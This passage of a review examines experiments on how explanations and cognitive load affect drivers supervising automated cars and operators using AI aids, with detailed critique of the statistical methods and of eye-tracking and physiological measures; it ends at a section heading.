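*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) found a clear interaction by collecting many responses from each person. Forty-five people watched videos of a car driving itself on an empty four-lane road until a cue appeared for three quarters of a second. In half of the trials, the cue's colour showed whether the coming task would be to change lane or to change speed, and in the other half it showed only that a task was coming. The task then gave a target lane or speed, and people pressed a left or right button.

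In half of the trials, after the cue and before the driving task, people had to decide whether a string of letters was a real German word. This interruption stood in for a phone ringing just as the driver takes over.

The informative cue saved 50 milliseconds without an interruption (b1) and 37 milliseconds after one (b1 + b3), so the interruption reduced the saving by 13 milliseconds (b3, p = 0.026). A stretched scale can't easily explain the smaller saving, because average response times with and without the interruption were almost the same, at 604 and 610 milliseconds. Error rates were around 1 percent in every condition, and the corresponding interaction was not significant.

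The researchers could detect such a small difference because each person gave about 45 usable responses in each of the four conditions. The result is informative about attention, but a car at 108 km/h covers only about 40 centimetres in 13 milliseconds, so the difference has no practical importance for braking.

The informative cue also slowed people in the other task. They took 787 milliseconds to judge the letters after an informative cue and 756 after an uninformative one, presumably because they were already preparing for the driving task. Over the whole interrupted sequence, the cue therefore saved about 37 milliseconds and added about 31. Berger and colleagues point out that real drivers can ignore a phone, whereas their participants had to answer the word task first, so a driver might keep more of the saving.

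The interaction changed with practice. It was absent at first, appeared after the first few trials and disappeared in the second half of the session. A driver facing their first takeover request in months is most like a participant in the first trials, when the interruption did not reliably reduce the cue's benefit. However, a moving average over 11 trials is an imprecise measure of the first few responses.

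Two features of the cue limit what we can learn about supervision from the experiment. The cue indicated what kind of action was coming, but not what the car had detected or why it needed help, so it was closer to an instruction than an explanation. It was also never wrong, so the experiment can't test whether interrupted people rely on a misleading message.

A simulator study at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland has a more suitable design. *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2023) describes it along with five others. Participants sat in a simulated Level 3 car for about an hour and did visual or auditory n-back tasks in 90-second sequences. The tasks were either 1-back (easier) or 3-back (harder), and some sequences had no task.

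Half of the participants had a mobile app with information about the driving environment. According to a project description, *The effect of instructions context-related information about car limitations* (2020), the app ran in split-screen on a tablet. Half of the participants had also read about the limitations of automated cars before driving. Each person faced five takeover requests, caused by a slope, the lane markings, a rock, rain and a deer. The researchers rotated the n-back tasks so that different people met the same hazard during different tasks.

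This design varies both explanations and load, so b3 can be estimated. In *The Effect of Instructions and Context-Related Information about Limitations*, Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 80 participants and reported encouraging results for awareness and takeover performance when people had both the instructions and the app. This doesn't show that the app would have helped by itself, or that it helped more during a 3-back than a 1-back.

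The study is also small for this purpose. Each person did five takeovers across three levels of difficulty, so they had only one or two per level. If each person has one score at each of two levels, and those scores have a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 80 people gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a b3 of about 0.6 standard deviations. A smaller difference would probably go undetected. However, the public dataset records who had the app, which task each person was doing and how well they took over, so other researchers could calculate b3 and its confidence interval.

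*A Contextual Multimodal System for Increasing Situation Awareness and Takeover Quality* (Capallera, Meteier and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment from the same project, in which 35 drivers did a 2-back task on a handheld device at certain moments. The experiment compared drivers who received extra information with drivers who did not. Lights on the dashboard showed how difficult the surroundings were, vibrations in the seat warned about obstacles and poor lane markings, and icons on the handheld device showed what the problem was.

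Drivers with this information were better at identifying potential problems and trusted the car more, but Capallera and colleagues found no improvement in how well they took over. Part of the gain in awareness may come from drivers repeating what the icons showed. With 35 people in two groups, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of nearly one standard deviation in takeover quality, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Both groups had the same secondary task, so comparing them gives no estimate of b3.

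### Controlling uninhabited vehicles

Experiments on uninhabited vehicles provide some of the strongest evidence that explanations improve decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues found that greater transparency made people more likely to accept correct advice, better at telling good advice from bad, and faster at making correct decisions. People also reported less workload. This fits the first prediction, that explanations save effort, but doesn't confirm it, because an aid that reduces workload under ordinary conditions could still be too much to process under heavy load.

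Rejecting wrong advice matters most for supervising a car, because it corresponds to catching a failure. The results for correct rejections are less consistent. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes experiments in which transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. But in the study with icons and graphics, the rate of correct rejections was no higher with more transparency.

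Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, examined whether transparency can offset the harm that time pressure does to accuracy and workload. This interaction is close to b3, with time pressure in place of a secondary task. Time pressure both strains people and leaves them less time to read an explanation, so an answer for time pressure would not settle the question for a driver who has six seconds and is on the phone.

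Plausible predictions about interactions can also turn out backwards. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that additional information improved people's decisions only when it came with a recommendation. They had expected it to help more without a recommendation, because people would need it more, and people did seem to study it more closely then. The argument that busy drivers will gain more from explanations because they need them more has the same form.

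*The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) provides the clearest support for the third prediction. Thirty people handled several tasks in a simulated drone control room, and an AI system helped with one by issuing alerts and showing basic information about what it perceived. The researchers varied the workload across three levels and told people to give the AI-assisted task high or low priority.

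As workload rose, people did worse on the assisted task and relied more on the AI system, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified fewer of its alerts, even though many were false. This pattern is consistent with relying on the system whether or not it is right. Workload did not significantly affect how often people used the explanations, but priority did. A busy supervisor may therefore skip an explanation because the task seems unimportant, in which case shortening the explanation would not help.

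The experiment can't show whether explanations improved or worsened this reliance, because its six conditions varied workload and priority but all included explanations. Alami and colleagues' participants could decide whether to check an alert, whereas a driver supervising a car gets no alert when the automation fails silently, and this difference probably matters.

### Hard pictures and wrong advice

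In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) estimated b3 directly, using data from 34 people who had to recognise objects in noisy pictures. People first had six seconds to choose one of four answers. They then saw the answer of an AI system, which was right 80 percent of the time, and could change their own. In one session, a heatmap over the picture also marked the areas that had influenced the system most.

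The researchers measured brain activity during the first decision and used it to sort each person's pictures into low and high mental workload. People's odds of resisting the system's wrong answers were about a tenth as high with high-workload pictures as with low-workload ones (odds ratio 0.10, 95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). Explanations had no significant effect on these odds, and their effect did not differ significantly between low and high workload.

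In this kind of model, the interaction term b3 multiplies the effect of explanations. The estimate was 0.49, meaning that explanations were about half as favourable to resisting wrong advice under high workload. But the interval ran from 0.16 to 1.37, so the data are compatible with a drastic loss of benefit, no change or a modest gain. Wrong answers were rare, with about 24 per person in each session, divided between the two levels of workload. The paper also reports identical figures for the effect of explanations on two different measures of reliance, which may be a copying error.

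The accuracy results went in the opposite direction. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by 1.14 under high workload and by 0.95 under low workload. Neither figure was reliably different from 1, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues argue that heatmaps are unsuitable for catching errors because the marked area often looks sensible even when the answer is wrong. A display of the objects a car has detected has the same problem, but a display of the car's plan can reveal an error. A poor result for heatmaps is therefore weak evidence about displays of the plan.

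The workload in this experiment also came from the pictures. People sorted into the high-workload condition could hardly make out the objects, so they may have accepted the system's answer because they had none of their own. A driver on a phone call, by contrast, could easily recognise the trailer but might not look at it.

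## Repeated measures, regression and mediation

Explanations and cognitive load affect how a supervisor responds, but so do differences between people and between hazards. The same person is also quicker on some occasions than on others. To estimate an explanation's effect, researchers have to separate it from this other variation. How well they can do so depends partly on whether each person supervises the car both with and without explanations (a within-person design) or different people supervise it in each condition (a between-person design).

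### The same drivers or different ones

A within-person design is more precise than a between-person design because it compares each driver with themselves. In an invented example, 40 drivers each face six failures, response times have a standard deviation of 1 second, and half of the variance comes from lasting differences between drivers. If half of the drivers always get explanations and the other half never do, the standard error of the estimated benefit is 0.24 seconds. If every driver faces three failures with explanations and three without, the standard error falls to 0.09 seconds. A between-person experiment would need about 280 drivers to match that precision. The advantage shrinks if explanations help some drivers much more than others.

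The drawback of repeated measures is that drivers take what they learned from the explanations into a later drive without them. They also get used to the simulator and tire. In the simulated drives of *Monotonous driving induces shifts in spatial attention as a function of handedness*, people's lane position varied more over time, but they responded faster to signals. Practice and fatigue may therefore improve one measure and worsen another in the same drive.

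Experiencing a failure probably changes drivers most, because only the first failure is a surprise. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that people took over sooner if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, used that meta-analysis to estimate the difference at around one second.

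The experiment in *Highly automated driving* avoided this problem by giving each of 113 drivers a single critical takeover. One response per driver is closer to real life, but it can't show how consistent any driver is.

In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, people on public roads experienced four takeover requests, and their attention to the road did not change significantly. However, a takeover request doesn't show drivers that the car can fail without warning. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports that drivers who experienced the system's limits trusted it less and monitored the road better than drivers in a companion study. If failures make drivers more vigilant, drivers without explanations may catch up with those who have them after the first one or two failures. An average over six failures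 would then understate the effect of explanations at the first failure.

A mixed design varies some conditions within people and others between them. In *How Can I Trust You?*, all 40 participants took both a low-risk and a high-risk drive, but each experienced a failure either early or late in a third drive. An experiment on explanations under load could vary load within people and explanations between them, because people would still remember what they had learned from an explanation display after it was removed, whereas they can simply stop doing a memory task.

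### What counterbalancing can and cannot repair

Counterbalancing means giving different people the conditions in different orders, so that practice and fatigue don't always favour the same one. A Latin square is a set of orders in which each condition appears in each position equally often. The simplest way to make one is by rotation, which for four conditions gives ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. But B directly follows A in three of these orders, so any after-effect of A falls mostly on B. A balanced Latin square, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, avoids this because each condition directly follows every other exactly once.

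*Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) used a balanced square to order eight combinations of load, traffic and lead time. The hazards were harder to shuffle in the simulator, so half of the drivers met the eight events in one order and half in reverse. This gave each event the same average position, but only cyclists ahead and a police car on the shoulder came first, so the surprise of a first takeover affected only those two events.

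Counterbalancing also fails when one condition affects later drives more than the other does. Suppose drivers respond in 3.0 seconds without explanations and 2.5 seconds with them, but those who have already had explanations respond in 2.7 seconds on a later drive without them. If half of the drivers take each order, the average without explanations is 2.85 seconds, so the estimated benefit is 0.35 seconds instead of 0.5. Researchers could avoid this bias by using only each person's first drive, but they would lose the precision of the within-person design.

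A fixed order, such as the one Taylor and colleagues used, is even worse. They acknowledge that trust formed on the first drive may have carried over to the second.

Experimenters can at least make the timing of a failure less predictable. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the takeover request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. Drivers couldn't predict exactly when it would come, but after a ten-minute practice drive and several takeovers, they knew to expect one.

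### From analysis of variance to mixed-effects models

Repeated-measures analysis of variance is the traditional method for within-person designs. The analyst averages each person's responses in each condition, then compares the differences between conditions with how much those differences vary from person to person. An average speedup of 0.4 seconds is convincing if nearly everyone is between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds faster, but much less so if some people are two seconds faster and others are one second slower.

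A repeated-measures ANOVA on each participant's averages has several weaknesses. It usually drops participants who have no data for one of the conditions, and it gives an average of two responses the same weight as an average of ten. With three or more conditions, it assumes that the differences between each pair of conditions have equal variance. It also averages over the hazards, so it can't show whether explanations help with some hazards and not others.

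A mixed-effects model uses each event separately:

time = (b0 + p0 + s0) + (b1 + p1 + s1) × explanation + error

Here b0 is the average response time without explanations, and b1 is the average effect of explanations. The *random intercepts* are p0, how much slower or faster a particular person is than average, and s0, how much slower or faster people respond in a particular scenario. The *random slopes*, p1 and s1, are how much the effect of explanations differs from b1 for that person and in that scenario. The error is whatever variation remains. In a between-person design, nobody drives both with and without explanations, so we can't estimate p1 from the data.

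The scenario terms matter because experimenters want to draw conclusions about hazards they did not stage. If the benefit of explanations varies between hazards with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, an experiment with six hazards estimates the average benefit with a standard error of about 0.16 seconds, even with ten thousand drivers, and using 24 hazards halves that error.

Mole and colleagues used a model of this kind to study silent failures under load. Twenty people each completed 192 short simulator trials in which the automation began steering off course on a bend, sometimes badly and sometimes almost imperceptibly. In half the trials, people also listened for target letters. The main outcome was the safety margin, which is the time remaining at takeover before the car would have left the lane. The model allowed both the average margin and its spread to differ from person to person.

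Load reduced the average margin by about 0.10 seconds (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.19) and probably increased its spread by about 10 percent (−2 to 22). About 61 percent of the total spread came from variation within the same person and 35 percent from differences between people, so a carmaker that knew a supervisor's average still could not predict their next response well.

These small changes have a larger effect on the slowest responses. In a failure that would take the car out of the lane in two seconds, 1.3 percent of the model's simulated drivers left the lane without load and 4.4 percent with load. Mole and colleagues regard these figures as a best case because their participants were expecting failures. When they added one second to allow for surprise, the predicted rate rose above 75 percent for typical bends on a rural road and a motorway. The experiment did not include explanations,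 but it shows why an explanation that saves a tenth of a second on average could still matter.

### Why 288 events are not 288 observations

Suppose 48 drivers each face six failures, half of them with a display and half without. An analyst who ignores which driver produced which response, as Huang and colleagues seem to have done, has 288 observations. But if each person contributes m events and their responses have a correlation of r, the events are worth only this many independent observations:

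effective number = total events / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 288 events provide as much information as 288 / 3.5, or about 82, independent observations. Standard errors that assume 288 independent observations are too small by a factor of about 1.9. A display that had no effect would then appear to have a significant one in about 29 percent of experiments instead of 5 percent.

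A random intercept for each driver corrects for this. For conditions that vary within drivers, such as load in the mixed design above, ignoring which driver gave each response instead makes the standard error too large, because the analysis no longer compares each driver with themselves.

### Success, late responses and many outcomes

Researchers usually use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a supervisor takes over in time. The model predicts the logarithm of the odds of success, where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. A coefficient of 0.8 multiplies the odds by about 2.2. That would raise success from 50 to 69 percent for a difficult hazard, but only from 90 to 95 percent for an easy one. Repeated responses from the same person still need random intercepts or a similar correction. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome,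 usually misses, for each coefficient.

Leaving non-responses out of average response times can hide much of a delay. If response times average 3.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second and the event ends after 4 seconds, 16 percent of responses are missing and the rest average 2.71 seconds. Suppose a distracting display raises the true average to 3.5 seconds. The share missing rises to 31 percent, but the average of the recorded responses rises only to 2.99 seconds. This increase of 0.28 seconds is little more than half of the true delay.

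The remedy is to treat missing responses as *censored*, meaning the analyst knows only that they would have come after the cut-off. Mole and colleagues did this for trials that ended before the person took over. This approach assumes that everyone would have responded eventually, but a driver who never noticed the hazard might not have.

Measuring many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. With 16 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 56 percent. Researchers can prevent this by choosing one main outcome in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each.

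Backward stepwise selection creates a similar problem within a single model. The analyst starts with many possible predictors, removes the weakest, refits the model and repeats this until only strong ones remain. Their p-values are too small because the calculation doesn't account for the analyst using the same data to choose them. If the display is removed as a predictor, readers never see an estimate of its effect. Mole and colleagues reduced the risk by registering their plans in advance and adding terms only when these improved predictions of data not used to fit the model.

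### Forty-eight drivers and six silent failures

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested explanations that repeat the car's mistakes, a situation most experiments avoid. Forty-eight people, in four groups of 12, supervised a simulated Level 2 car. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a second saw the planned path as a green line on the road, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

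Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the car met a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board, and no alarm sounded. The display left out the box around the hazard, showed a path running into the hazard, or both. The researchers recorded whether drivers took over in time and how much time was left when they did. Drivers had no secondary task, so the experiment tests whether explanations help drivers with silent failures, but not whether they help under cognitive load.

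All drivers had experienced one silent failure on a practice drive, so even the first measured failure was not a complete surprise. The failures occurred at fixed points on a loop, and the researchers varied only the starting point. Each scenario appeared equally often in each position but almost always followed the same other scenario.

The perception display raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by an average of 0.61 points compared with no display (ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7). The planned path raised trust by about 16 points and the combined display by about 21 (ratings ranged from 0 to 91). Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed, so higher trust was not obviously a good result.

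These differences may be less certain than they look. Wang and colleagues describe a random intercept for each driver, but the published results for trust imply a standard error of about 5 points. That is close to the 4.5 points expected if 288 different people had each given one rating, whereas a correlation of 0.5 between each driver's ratings would give about 8.5. With a standard error of 8.5, neither trust difference would be significant after correction for comparing several displays, and the same check gives reason to doubt the awareness result. A correlation near zero would be surprising, because a driver's trust ratings after two failures are presumably quite similar. The check is rough because it uses rounded figures, but the raw data could settle the matter.

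The number of events is also unclear. A summary table lists 218 events, of which 186 were successful takeovers and 32 had no takeover, but 48 drivers with six failures each would give 288. The paper does not explain the other 70 events, and depending on their outcomes, the overall success rate could be from 65 to 89 percent.

The success model has 12 coefficients but, by that count, only 32 misses, far fewer than the rule of thumb requires. It also includes awareness, so its non-significant result for the displays (p = 0.2) does not measure their overall effect. The model for time left at takeover omits the displays, apparently because stepwise selection removed them. Wang and colleagues call these regressions exploratory because they tested many predictors and outcomes on a small sample.

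Lighting and hazard type had much clearer effects than the displays. Drivers took over with about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night, and about 1.1 seconds more when the hazard was visible from the start. The discussion section suggests that night driving made people more vigilant and reports higher awareness at night, but the results show it was lower.

### What the indirect effects show

Wang and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether the displays worked by raising awareness. A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause has its effect. The analysis estimates how much a display changes awareness (a) and how strongly awareness predicts success among drivers with the same display (b). The indirect effect is a × b. The direct effect is any remaining difference between the display and no display, and the total effect is the sum of the two.

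For the perception display, a was 0.840 and b was 0.512, which gives an indirect effect of about 0.43. All three indirect effects on success were significant, and none of the direct effects was. The paper does not report total effects, and its appendix contains only model fit measures. The last column below is the sum of the published direct and indirect effects.

| Display | Indirect effect through awareness (95% interval) | Direct effect (95% interval) | Implied total |
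|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.431 (0.173 to 0.688) | 0.009 (−0.679 to 0.696) | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 (0.084 to 0.570) | −0.342 (−0.998 to 0.313) | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 (0.019 to 0.400) | −0.018 (−0.636 to 0.601) | 0.191 |

The numbers are on a scale like that of the z function in signal detection theory. If drivers without a display caught 80 percent of failures, the implied totals would mean that drivers caught about 90 percent with the perception display, 80 percent with the planned path and 85 percent with both.

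These totals are very uncertain. If the errors in the direct and indirect effects were independent, the 95 percent interval for the perception display would run from about −0.3 to 1.2, which is compatible with anything from a fall from 80 to about 71 percent to a rise to 98 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any of the displays helped drivers catch more failures. For the planned path, the best estimate is no change, despite the significant indirect effect.

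Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as consistent with full mediation, meaning that the displays worked only through awareness. But the interval for the perception display's direct effect runs from −0.679 to 0.696, so the data don't rule out a substantial direct effect. The path model also uses one value of b for all the displays, whereas in the earlier regression the relationship between awareness and success differed between them.

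A more basic problem is that the researchers randomised the displays but not awareness. A rested or skilled driver may feel more aware and also take over more reliably, without the feeling causing the success. Randomising the displays does not remove this problem, because b compares drivers with the same display.

Drivers also rated their awareness after they had taken over or failed to. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian is likely to report having understood the scene better than someone who has just hit one. The outcome may therefore have influenced the rating, rather than awareness influencing the outcome.

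Such ratings can make a useless display appear to work through awareness. Suppose a display makes drivers feel better informed but has no effect on takeovers. If success also makes drivers rate their awareness higher, both a and b are positive, and so is the indirect effect. Since the total effect is zero, the direct effect must be equally large and negative. The planned path's estimates, 0.327 for the indirect effect and −0.342 for the direct effect, fit this pattern closely, but they don't prove that this happened, because the direct effect could also be zero.

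The analysis of the time left at takeover gives a different ranking. Adding the published direct and indirect effects gives totals of about 0.30 for the perception display, 0.28 for the planned path and 0.45 for both, apparently in seconds. Most of the combined display's total effect is direct, and only the perception display had a significant indirect effect. This model also did not meet one of the paper's criteria for acceptable fit.

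Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the awareness ratings were retrospective and that knowing the outcome could have influenced them. They also note that their groups were small, that a simulator cannot reproduce the danger of a real road and that they did not analyse how well people drove after taking over. They calculated a power of only 0.43 to detect a medium-sized effect of the displays, so they were more likely to miss such an effect than to find it. Their calculation appears to assume a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same driver.

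Wang and colleagues classified takeovers outside the failure periods as errors but did not report how many there were with each display. A display might therefore have improved success only by making drivers more willing to intervene. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) did measure how often drivers switched off the automation themselves. It reports that sharing the car's awareness of the situation reduced this number without delaying drivers' response to takeovers.

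### A better test

A stronger experiment would randomly assign each driver to see explanations, a similar-looking but uninformative overlay, or no overlay for the whole experiment. Each driver would experience every level of load, with the order balanced across drivers. Practice would include no failures, and the first silent failure would come while the driver was doing the demanding secondary task.

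The main outcome would be whether drivers caught that first failure. The experiment would need about 120 drivers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 70 to 85 percent in the share who caught it. That is ten times as many as Wang and colleagues had per display, but each driver would need to give only one response for this comparison.

The rest of the session could then measure consistency, with more failures scattered among many harmless events. *PADA-AD Test* reports a change in this direction to a standardised takeover test. After trying the test on six people, its developers reduced the number of scenarios and added more, and more varied, distractor scenarios. A mixed-effects model, with random effects for drivers and scenarios, could estimate how explanations affected both timely and needless takeovers. The model would leave out awareness so that the coefficient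 for explanations gave their total effect.

To find out whether awareness caused any improvement, the researchers would need to measure awareness before the driver acted and also change it independently of the explanations. For instance, they could show a brief flash near the hazard in a random half of the failures to draw the driver's eyes to it. If drivers then noticed the hazard more often but took over no more reliably, noticing would probably not be what limits them. If they did take over more reliably, the researchers would still have to rule out that the flash had simply acted as an alarm, and testing a flash of the same brightness elsewhere on the screen would help them do so.

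## What eye-tracking and other bodily signals show

In the study by Wang, He and colleagues, drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew how it had turned out. Bodily signals avoid this problem because researchers can record them while the hazard is still approaching, without interrupting the driver. But these signals are hard to interpret, because inferring that a driver was overloaded from pupil width or the time between heartbeats requires assumptions that often fail in a car.

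### What the instruments record

| Signal | What researchers compute | Usual interpretation | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations and glances | Time spent on each area, number of looks, time until the first look | Where attention goes | Size, position and novelty of a display |
| Gaze dispersion | Standard deviation of the gaze angle | A narrow spread suggests mental load | Bends, traffic, where a display sits |
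| Pupil diameter | Average change from a baseline | A wider pupil suggests effort | Light, surprise, fatigue, gaze direction |
| Blinks | Blinks per minute, length of each blink | Few blinks suggest visual demand, long ones sleepiness | Talking, dry air, contact lenses |
| Heart-rate variability | Variation between successive heartbeats | Low variability suggests load | Breathing, speech, age, fitness |
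| Skin conductance | Average level, number of brief rises | Higher values suggest arousal | Heat, movement, surprise |
| EEG alpha | Power of brain waves at 8–12 cycles per second | Low power suggests load | Drowsiness, closed eyes |

An eye tracker estimates the direction of a person's gaze, often 50 or 60 times a second. Software divides the recording into fixations, when the eye is nearly still, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. Researchers outline areas such as the road and the display, then add up the fixations in each. A glance is one visit to an area and can contain several fixations.

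*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) used such measures with 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. While the car drove itself and they had no other task, people fixated for long periods on a tablet that showed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks and how well the car perceived its surroundings. Long fixations show that a display attracts the eyes, but people may keep looking because it is useful, because it is hard to read or because nothing else is happening.

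Gaze dispersion is harder to interpret when only one group has a display. Drivers doing a purely mental task, such as a spoken 2-back, tend to stare at the middle of the road, so researchers treat a narrow spread of gaze as a sign of load. But glances at a display widen the spread. A driver who looks straight ahead 90 percent of the time and at a console 30 degrees to the side for the other 10 percent has a standard deviation of 9 degrees without checking a mirror or a side street. For a fair comparison, researchers have to calculate dispersion only from looks at the road.

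Automation itself also changes where drivers look. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people look further ahead along the road when the car steers. The researchers suggest that people who aren't steering are less certain of the car's path and look ahead to compensate, so looking further ahead may not be a sign of better anticipation.

Heart-rate variability takes more calculation. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, used a common measure called RMSSD:

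RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive intervals)

If four intervals between heartbeats last 800, 840, 810 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −30 and 20, and their root mean square (RMSSD) is √(2,900 / 3), or about 31 milliseconds. If the software missed the beat between the two middle intervals, it would record one interval of 1,650 milliseconds. In an otherwise similar one-minute recording, that error would raise RMSSD to about 145 milliseconds. Lohani and colleagues therefore inspected their recordings by eye and corrected the beats. It also takes about a minute of heartbeats to get a reasonably stable RMSSD, so it can describe a period of monitoring but not the few seconds in which a driver does or doesn't brake.

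A brief rise in skin conductance follows its cause by a second or more and looks much the same for effort, fear and surprise. The number of rises also depends on the length of the recording, which may explain the low counts in Azimi and colleagues' memory task.

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Lohani and colleagues removed the traces of blinks and eye movements, discarded one-second segments with implausibly large voltage swings, and calculated alpha power from the rest. Alpha power tends to fall with cognitive load and rise with relaxation.

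Researchers can also average the brain's responses to many brief signals, such as beeps. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* treats smaller N1 and P3 waves in this response as a sign of reduced attention. But a driver who is concentrating on the road may also respond weakly to a beep.

### Baselines, light and lost data

Bodily signals differ far more between people than they change with load in any one person. One driver's pupil may widen from 3.0 to 3.3 millimetres during a hard task while another's stays at 5, so someone comparing raw diameters would wrongly conclude that the second driver was under more load. Researchers therefore subtract a baseline, measured in the same person in a comparable state without the task.

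A comparable baseline is hard to get for pupil size, because pupils shrink to about 2 millimetres in bright light and can open to 8 in the dark, whereas mental effort usually widens them by less than half a millimetre. A baseline recorded with a grey screen is of little use once the person is looking at a bright console or a dark stretch of road. Researchers can match the brightness of the displays, or show each person the same scenes and displays beforehand with no supervising to do, and subtract the pupil size recorded then at each point. Comparing moments when people are looking in the same direction also helps, because a pupil may measure narrower when the eye is turned away from the camera.

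Eye trackers also lose data. The tracker used in *Adaptive automation* sometimes lost sight of drivers' eyes, more often with some drivers than with others. The researchers used a time filter to bridge short gaps, such as blinks. Longer gaps can bias the results, because trackers are most likely to lose track of the eyes when someone looks down, squints or nods off.

Researchers should report how much eye-tracking data they lost in each condition, because uneven losses can make a display seem less distracting than it was. Suppose a driver looks at the road 70 percent of the time and at a low-mounted display 30 percent, and the tracker loses half of the data from the display glances. The road's share of the remaining data is then 70 / 85, or 82 percent.

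### Ease or disengagement

Cognitive load may widen the pupil, but so can dim light or surprise, so a wide pupil does not establish load even in a clean recording. In an invented example, a driver is under heavy load for 20 percent of a drive, and the pupil exceeds some threshold in 80 percent of the loaded moments and 30 percent of the others. Loaded moments with a wide pupil then make up 16 percent of the drive and unloaded ones 24 percent, so only 40 percent of the wide-pupil moments involve load.

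Signs of low load are just as ambiguous. If explanations make supervisors' pupils smaller, the job may have become easier, or the supervisors may have stopped checking the car. Secondary-task scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, because both free up capacity for the secondary task. The table shows how we would expect supervisors with explanations to differ from those without them if both groups did the same secondary task.

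| What the explanations did | Load signals | First look at the hazard | Secondary-task score | Silent failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made supervision easier | Lower | As early or earlier | Same or better | As many or more |
| Led people to leave the job to the car | Lower | Later or never | Same or better | Fewer |
| Made people drowsy | Lower | Later or never | Worse | Fewer |
| Added to the load | Higher | Same or later | Worse | As many or fewer |
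| Only made the view brighter | Smaller pupils, others unchanged | Same | Same | Same |

These signatures are expected rather than established, and a display could easily have two of these effects at once. An experiment without failures leaves the last column empty, and then even many physiological measurements can't reliably distinguish ease from over-reliance. Response variability can also help, since occasional very slow responses among normal ones suggest lapses of attention.

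### The Nanjing study

Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology combined several of these measures in *From Black Box to Transparency* (2025). Twenty-nine people each took three simulated drives of up to three minutes in an automated car, with a different display each time and in random order:

- The black-box condition showed only the road.
- The standard display added information such as speed and navigation on a console.
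- The enhanced display also projected the car's path onto the windscreen as a blue dashed line and showed sensor images on the console.

During each drive, a car ahead slowed abruptly and a pedestrian stepped onto a crossing. The researchers counted an intervention whenever someone pressed the brake.

Pupils were smallest with the enhanced display. The abstract reports a 15.3 percent decrease and describes it as a sign of lower cognitive load. The displays made no significant difference to how often, how long or how hard people braked. In each of the first two conditions, about 38 percent of people braked at least once, which works out to 11 people, compared with about 28 percent, or 8 people, with the enhanced display.

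The pupil result is hard to interpret because the displays differed in visual content as well as in how much they explained. Sensor images on a console add light, and people may look at the console more. The paper describes no control for brightness and no pupil baseline, and the simulator varied the weather at random. For a 4-millimetre pupil, a 15.3 percent difference is about 0.6 millimetres, which is more than mental effort usually produces. Light may well account for part of it.

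The other eye measures are equally ambiguous. People made fewer saccades in the black-box condition than with the standard display, which the researchers attribute to passive, disengaged monitoring. Total fixation time was shorter with the enhanced display than with the standard one, which they suggest reflects more efficient processing. Both explanations are possible, but people in the black-box condition, who had only the road to watch, may instead have been at ease, and people with the enhanced display may have stopped checking. The blue line also lay on top of the road, so a person studying the display could count as looking outside.

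The paper also contradicts itself. The results section reports the largest pupils with the standard display, but the discussion attributes them first to the black-box condition and later to the standard display. In the results, the average usefulness ratings are 3.1 out of 5 for the black box, 4.3 for the standard display and 3.6 for the enhanced one, yet in the discussion the enhanced display is rated highest. The researchers may have swapped two labels, but the text doesn't show where. They also report both that the displays did not differ in the effort needed to understand them and that the enhanced display took significantly more effort than the standard one.

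The paper is at least consistent in reporting that participants' pupils were smallest with the enhanced display. But the experiment had no secondary task, so it can't show how any display works under cognitive load. The paper also describes no failures of the car, so people probably had no need to brake. Eight people braked with the enhanced display and eleven without it, a difference that may reflect better judgment or more trust in the car. The paper draws conclusions about trust, although none of its four questionnaire items measured it.

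### Looking at a hazard without acting

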